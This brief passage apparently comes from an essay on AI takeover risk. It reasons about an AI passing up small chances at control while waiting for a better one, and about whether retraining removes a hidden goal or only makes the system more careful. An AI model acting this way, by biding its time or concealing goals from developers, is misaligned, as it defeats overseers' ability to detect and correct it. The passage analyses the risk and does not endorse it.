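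But the AI would probably expect people to regain control after these smaller opportunities, which makes them different from the one people most need to know about. If it passes them up, it may not want control or may be waiting for a better chance. If it takes them, developers will learn that their training failed, and after training it again they will have to judge whether they have removed the goal or only made the system more careful.
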